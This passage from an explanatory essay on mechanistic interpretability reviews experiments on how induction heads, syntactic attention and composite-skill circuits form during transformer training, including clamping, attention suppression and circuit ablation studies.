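In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened while the circuit was forming. They trained a two-layer transformer on short sequences containing two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label, using the context because the labels were random in every sequence.

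For a long time, the model guessed between the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50% accuracy. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. To find out why the rise was so sudden, the researchers used a method they call clamping, in which they fixed some of the network's internal activations at ideal values from the start and let the rest develop through training.

They explain the idea with a toy model whose output is a product of three quantities. With single numbers and a target of 1, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$, and gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

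$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc).$$

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.1, $a$ grows at a rate of about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, $a$ grows at a rate of 0.9, 90 times as fast. While any one of them is small, the other two grow slowly, so the loss stays nearly flat and then drops.

The induction circuit behaved much the same way. Its three parts were the previous-token step, query-key matching, and label copying.

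| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three parts | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |
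| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

Supplying the previous-token step made the rest faster to learn, so it was a prerequisite in the weaker sense. But matching and copying each still slowed the learning of the other, so the parts didn't form a simple sequence. Neither attending to the right label nor copying it is of much use until the head can do both.

Singh and colleagues also used clamping to show that measurements on checkpoints can be misleading. When they inserted perfect matching into each checkpoint from an ordinary run, copying still seemed to appear suddenly. But when they supplied perfect matching throughout training, copying improved smoothly. Copying appeared suddenly in the ordinary run because of its interaction with the other parts, which measurements on checkpoints alone could not reveal.

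They could also trace a delay to a particular part of the circuit. Adding more kinds of character delayed the whole circuit by making matching slower to learn, while copying took no longer. Adding more labels delayed it by making copying, instead of matching, slower to learn.

Tests on the finished model would have missed much of this because several of the eight heads in the second layer had become strong induction heads and could substitute for one another. Removing any one of them hardly changed accuracy, and removing the strongest lowered it by only about one percentage point. Someone who removed the heads one at a time might conclude that induction heads weren't important for the task.

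The interventions had side effects. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. Supplying the whole previous-token step made the task slightly easier than a naturally learned step would, because the clamp kept the copied information separate from the original token.

In another test, the researchers fixed the first layer's weights at those of a fully trained network. The second layer learned much faster when the trained network had started from the same random weights as the new one. A later head has to learn where an earlier head writes its information, so having a previous-token head somewhere in the network isn't enough.

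More examples of a skill may not help if they come too early. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gave extra weight to repeated patterns during short periods of training. This delayed or prevented induction when done early, but sped it up from about step 4,000. The paper attributes the early harm to interference between examples. The same result might also occur if the extra examples became useful only once the necessary parts had begun to form, but the experiment didn't test that directly.

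Induction heads don't seem to be a strict prerequisite for every kind of learning from a prompt. When Şahin and colleagues masked the targets that reward copying, their model developed fewer and weaker induction heads. It still formed the heads that carry function vectors, which remained important for tasks such as naming a country's capital.

### Attention to grammar before grammatical ability

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied the relationship between where a model attends and how well it handles grammar. This relationship is much looser than the known mechanism that the work on induction heads began with. They trained BERT models, which predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Some heads in such models come to attend to a word's grammatical neighbours. For example, when predicting "nests" in "builds ugly nests", one head might attend to "ugly" and another to "builds".

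This attention pattern appeared abruptly, at about the same point in every run. The models' scores on BLiMP, the set of grammar tests, began to rise sharply only afterwards. That order fits the idea that grammatical ability depends on the pattern, but a third change could have caused both.

To test the dependence, they added a term to the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

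$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss on hidden words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between $x_i$ and a given word in that set. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses attention to grammatical neighbours, and a negative one encourages it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
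|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conclude that the attention pattern is necessary for complex grammar. The figures support a weaker claim for BLiMP as a whole, because the suppressed models kept about 70% of the normal models' advantage over the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. Models that attended more to grammatical neighbours weren't better at grammar, whether the researchers encouraged this attention or it varied naturally between seeds, so perhaps a model needs only a certain amount.

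Suppression also made the models worse at predicting words in general. A word's grammatical neighbours are often the best clues to what it is, so the penalty discourages the model from using valuable information as well as from organising its attention by grammar. Penalising attention to an equal number of unrelated words, or testing an ability that has little to do with grammar, would help separate these effects.

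Brief suppression helps, which suggests that the attention pattern also competes with something useful. While the pattern was suppressed, the loss began to fall sharply at about step 6,000, well before the drop at 20,000 to 30,000 steps in normal models. The researchers infer that the models were learning another strategy, which may treat a sentence more like an unordered collection of words. Early attention to grammar would normally interfere with that strategy.

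Models trained with the attention pattern suppressed for 3,000 steps then acquired it sooner and more strongly than normal models did. Something they learned in the meantime may have made it easier to acquire. The advantage of this brief suppression was small and no longer significant after longer training. When suppression lasted much longer, attention to grammatical neighbours never rose abruptly. Results were worst when suppression was lifted while the model was partway through learning the other strategy.

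A brief attempt to delay the attention pattern made it appear earlier, which complicates the prediction that delaying a prerequisite delays the skills that depend on it. Blocking one strategy also gives another a chance to develop, so a later change in grammatical ability may be partly due to what the model learned instead.

Strategies can also help each other while they compete. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a transformer that first learned from the context and then shifted to a strategy that relied more on the weights. Intervening on the final model would not reveal the first strategy's role earlier in training.

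### Deleting messages in the number-naming model

In September 2026, Minniti and colleagues tested whether the 13 units they had recovered from their number-naming transformer used one another's results. Most of these units had developed in separate waves. The researchers left the transformer intact and built a smaller network to imitate it, in which an earlier unit could send its result to a later one. The fitting procedure penalised these connections, so only those that improved the imitation could survive, and four did.

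The imitation was normally accurate on about 85% of words. Deleting all four messages lowered its accuracy by 8 percentage points, while replacing them with matched messages lowered it by 2.5 points. The later units therefore used the messages they received, although much of the damage from deletion may have come from having no message at all rather than from losing its particular content.

The transformer may not work the same way. The imitation chose the same word as the transformer about 85% of the time, but it wrote only 46% of whole number names correctly, compared with 70% for the transformer. Minniti and colleagues say that the four connections are not the only possible description of the transformer's circuit. The test also doesn't show whether the later units could have formed without the earlier ones.

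### Removing what only the composite uses

A study from July 2026 came closer to separating a composite skill from its components. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million weights to write single steps of proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. One component task was to prove "p and q" from proofs of p and q. One composite task was to prove "(p and q) or r" from the same proofs.

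For each task, they searched for a circuit, a set of parts that still gives the right answer when they ablate everything else. They then removed the parts that were in a composite task's circuit but not in the circuit of either component task. The table gives accuracy on the composite tasks for two models trained with 75% of their weights held at zero. One had gone through reinforcement learning, and the other had trained only on correct answers, from a more varied set of examples.

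| Composite task | With reinforcement learning: before and after removal | Without: before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or r | 100%, 93% | 85.5%, 85.5% |
| (p or q) and r | 99.5%, 94% | 99.5%, 98.5% |
| (p and q) or (r and s) | 99%, 46% | 85%, 84.5% |
| (p and q) and r | 99.5%, 40.5% | 99.5%, 0% |
| (p or q) or r | 97.5%, 29.5% | 70%, 70% |

Accuracy on the component tasks stayed at 99.5% or more in both models. So for at least some composites, the model relies on machinery for combining that it doesn't need for the components. This fits the finding that models can do the component tasks and still need a lot of training to combine them. But the removal had almost no effect on four of the five composites in the model without reinforcement learning.

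To test whether a composite reuses its components' circuits, which the removal doesn't show, Sheng and Fu kept only those circuits and ablated everything else. The sparse models retained 92% of their target predictions on composites, compared with 72% when the circuits kept were those of less closely related component tasks and 33% when random parts were kept. Some of the reuse was therefore specific to the composite's own components, but much of what the circuits shared may have been the format of a proof.

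These figures appear to conflict with the table. If the component circuits are nearly enough by themselves, removing only the composite's extra parts shouldn't reduce accuracy to 40%. But the conflict may not be real, because the 92% is an average over three seeds and uses a different measure, while the table covers one seed per model.

The method researchers use to find circuits also affects which parts count as extra. A part that narrowly misses selection for a component skill's circuit looks as if only the composite skill uses it. Sheng and Fu compared the ten most prominent attention heads in an ordinary model and a sparse one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.67 when they broke ties by list order and 0.03 when they broke them at random.

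These methods would be much harder to apply to the gerund in capitals. Singh and colleagues used a network small enough to train on a laptop in seven minutes, and they knew exactly what a perfect previous-token head should produce. Nobody knows what a perfect gerund mechanism would produce inside a large language model, or how to suppress that mechanism from the first step of training without disturbing other skills that share its weights.
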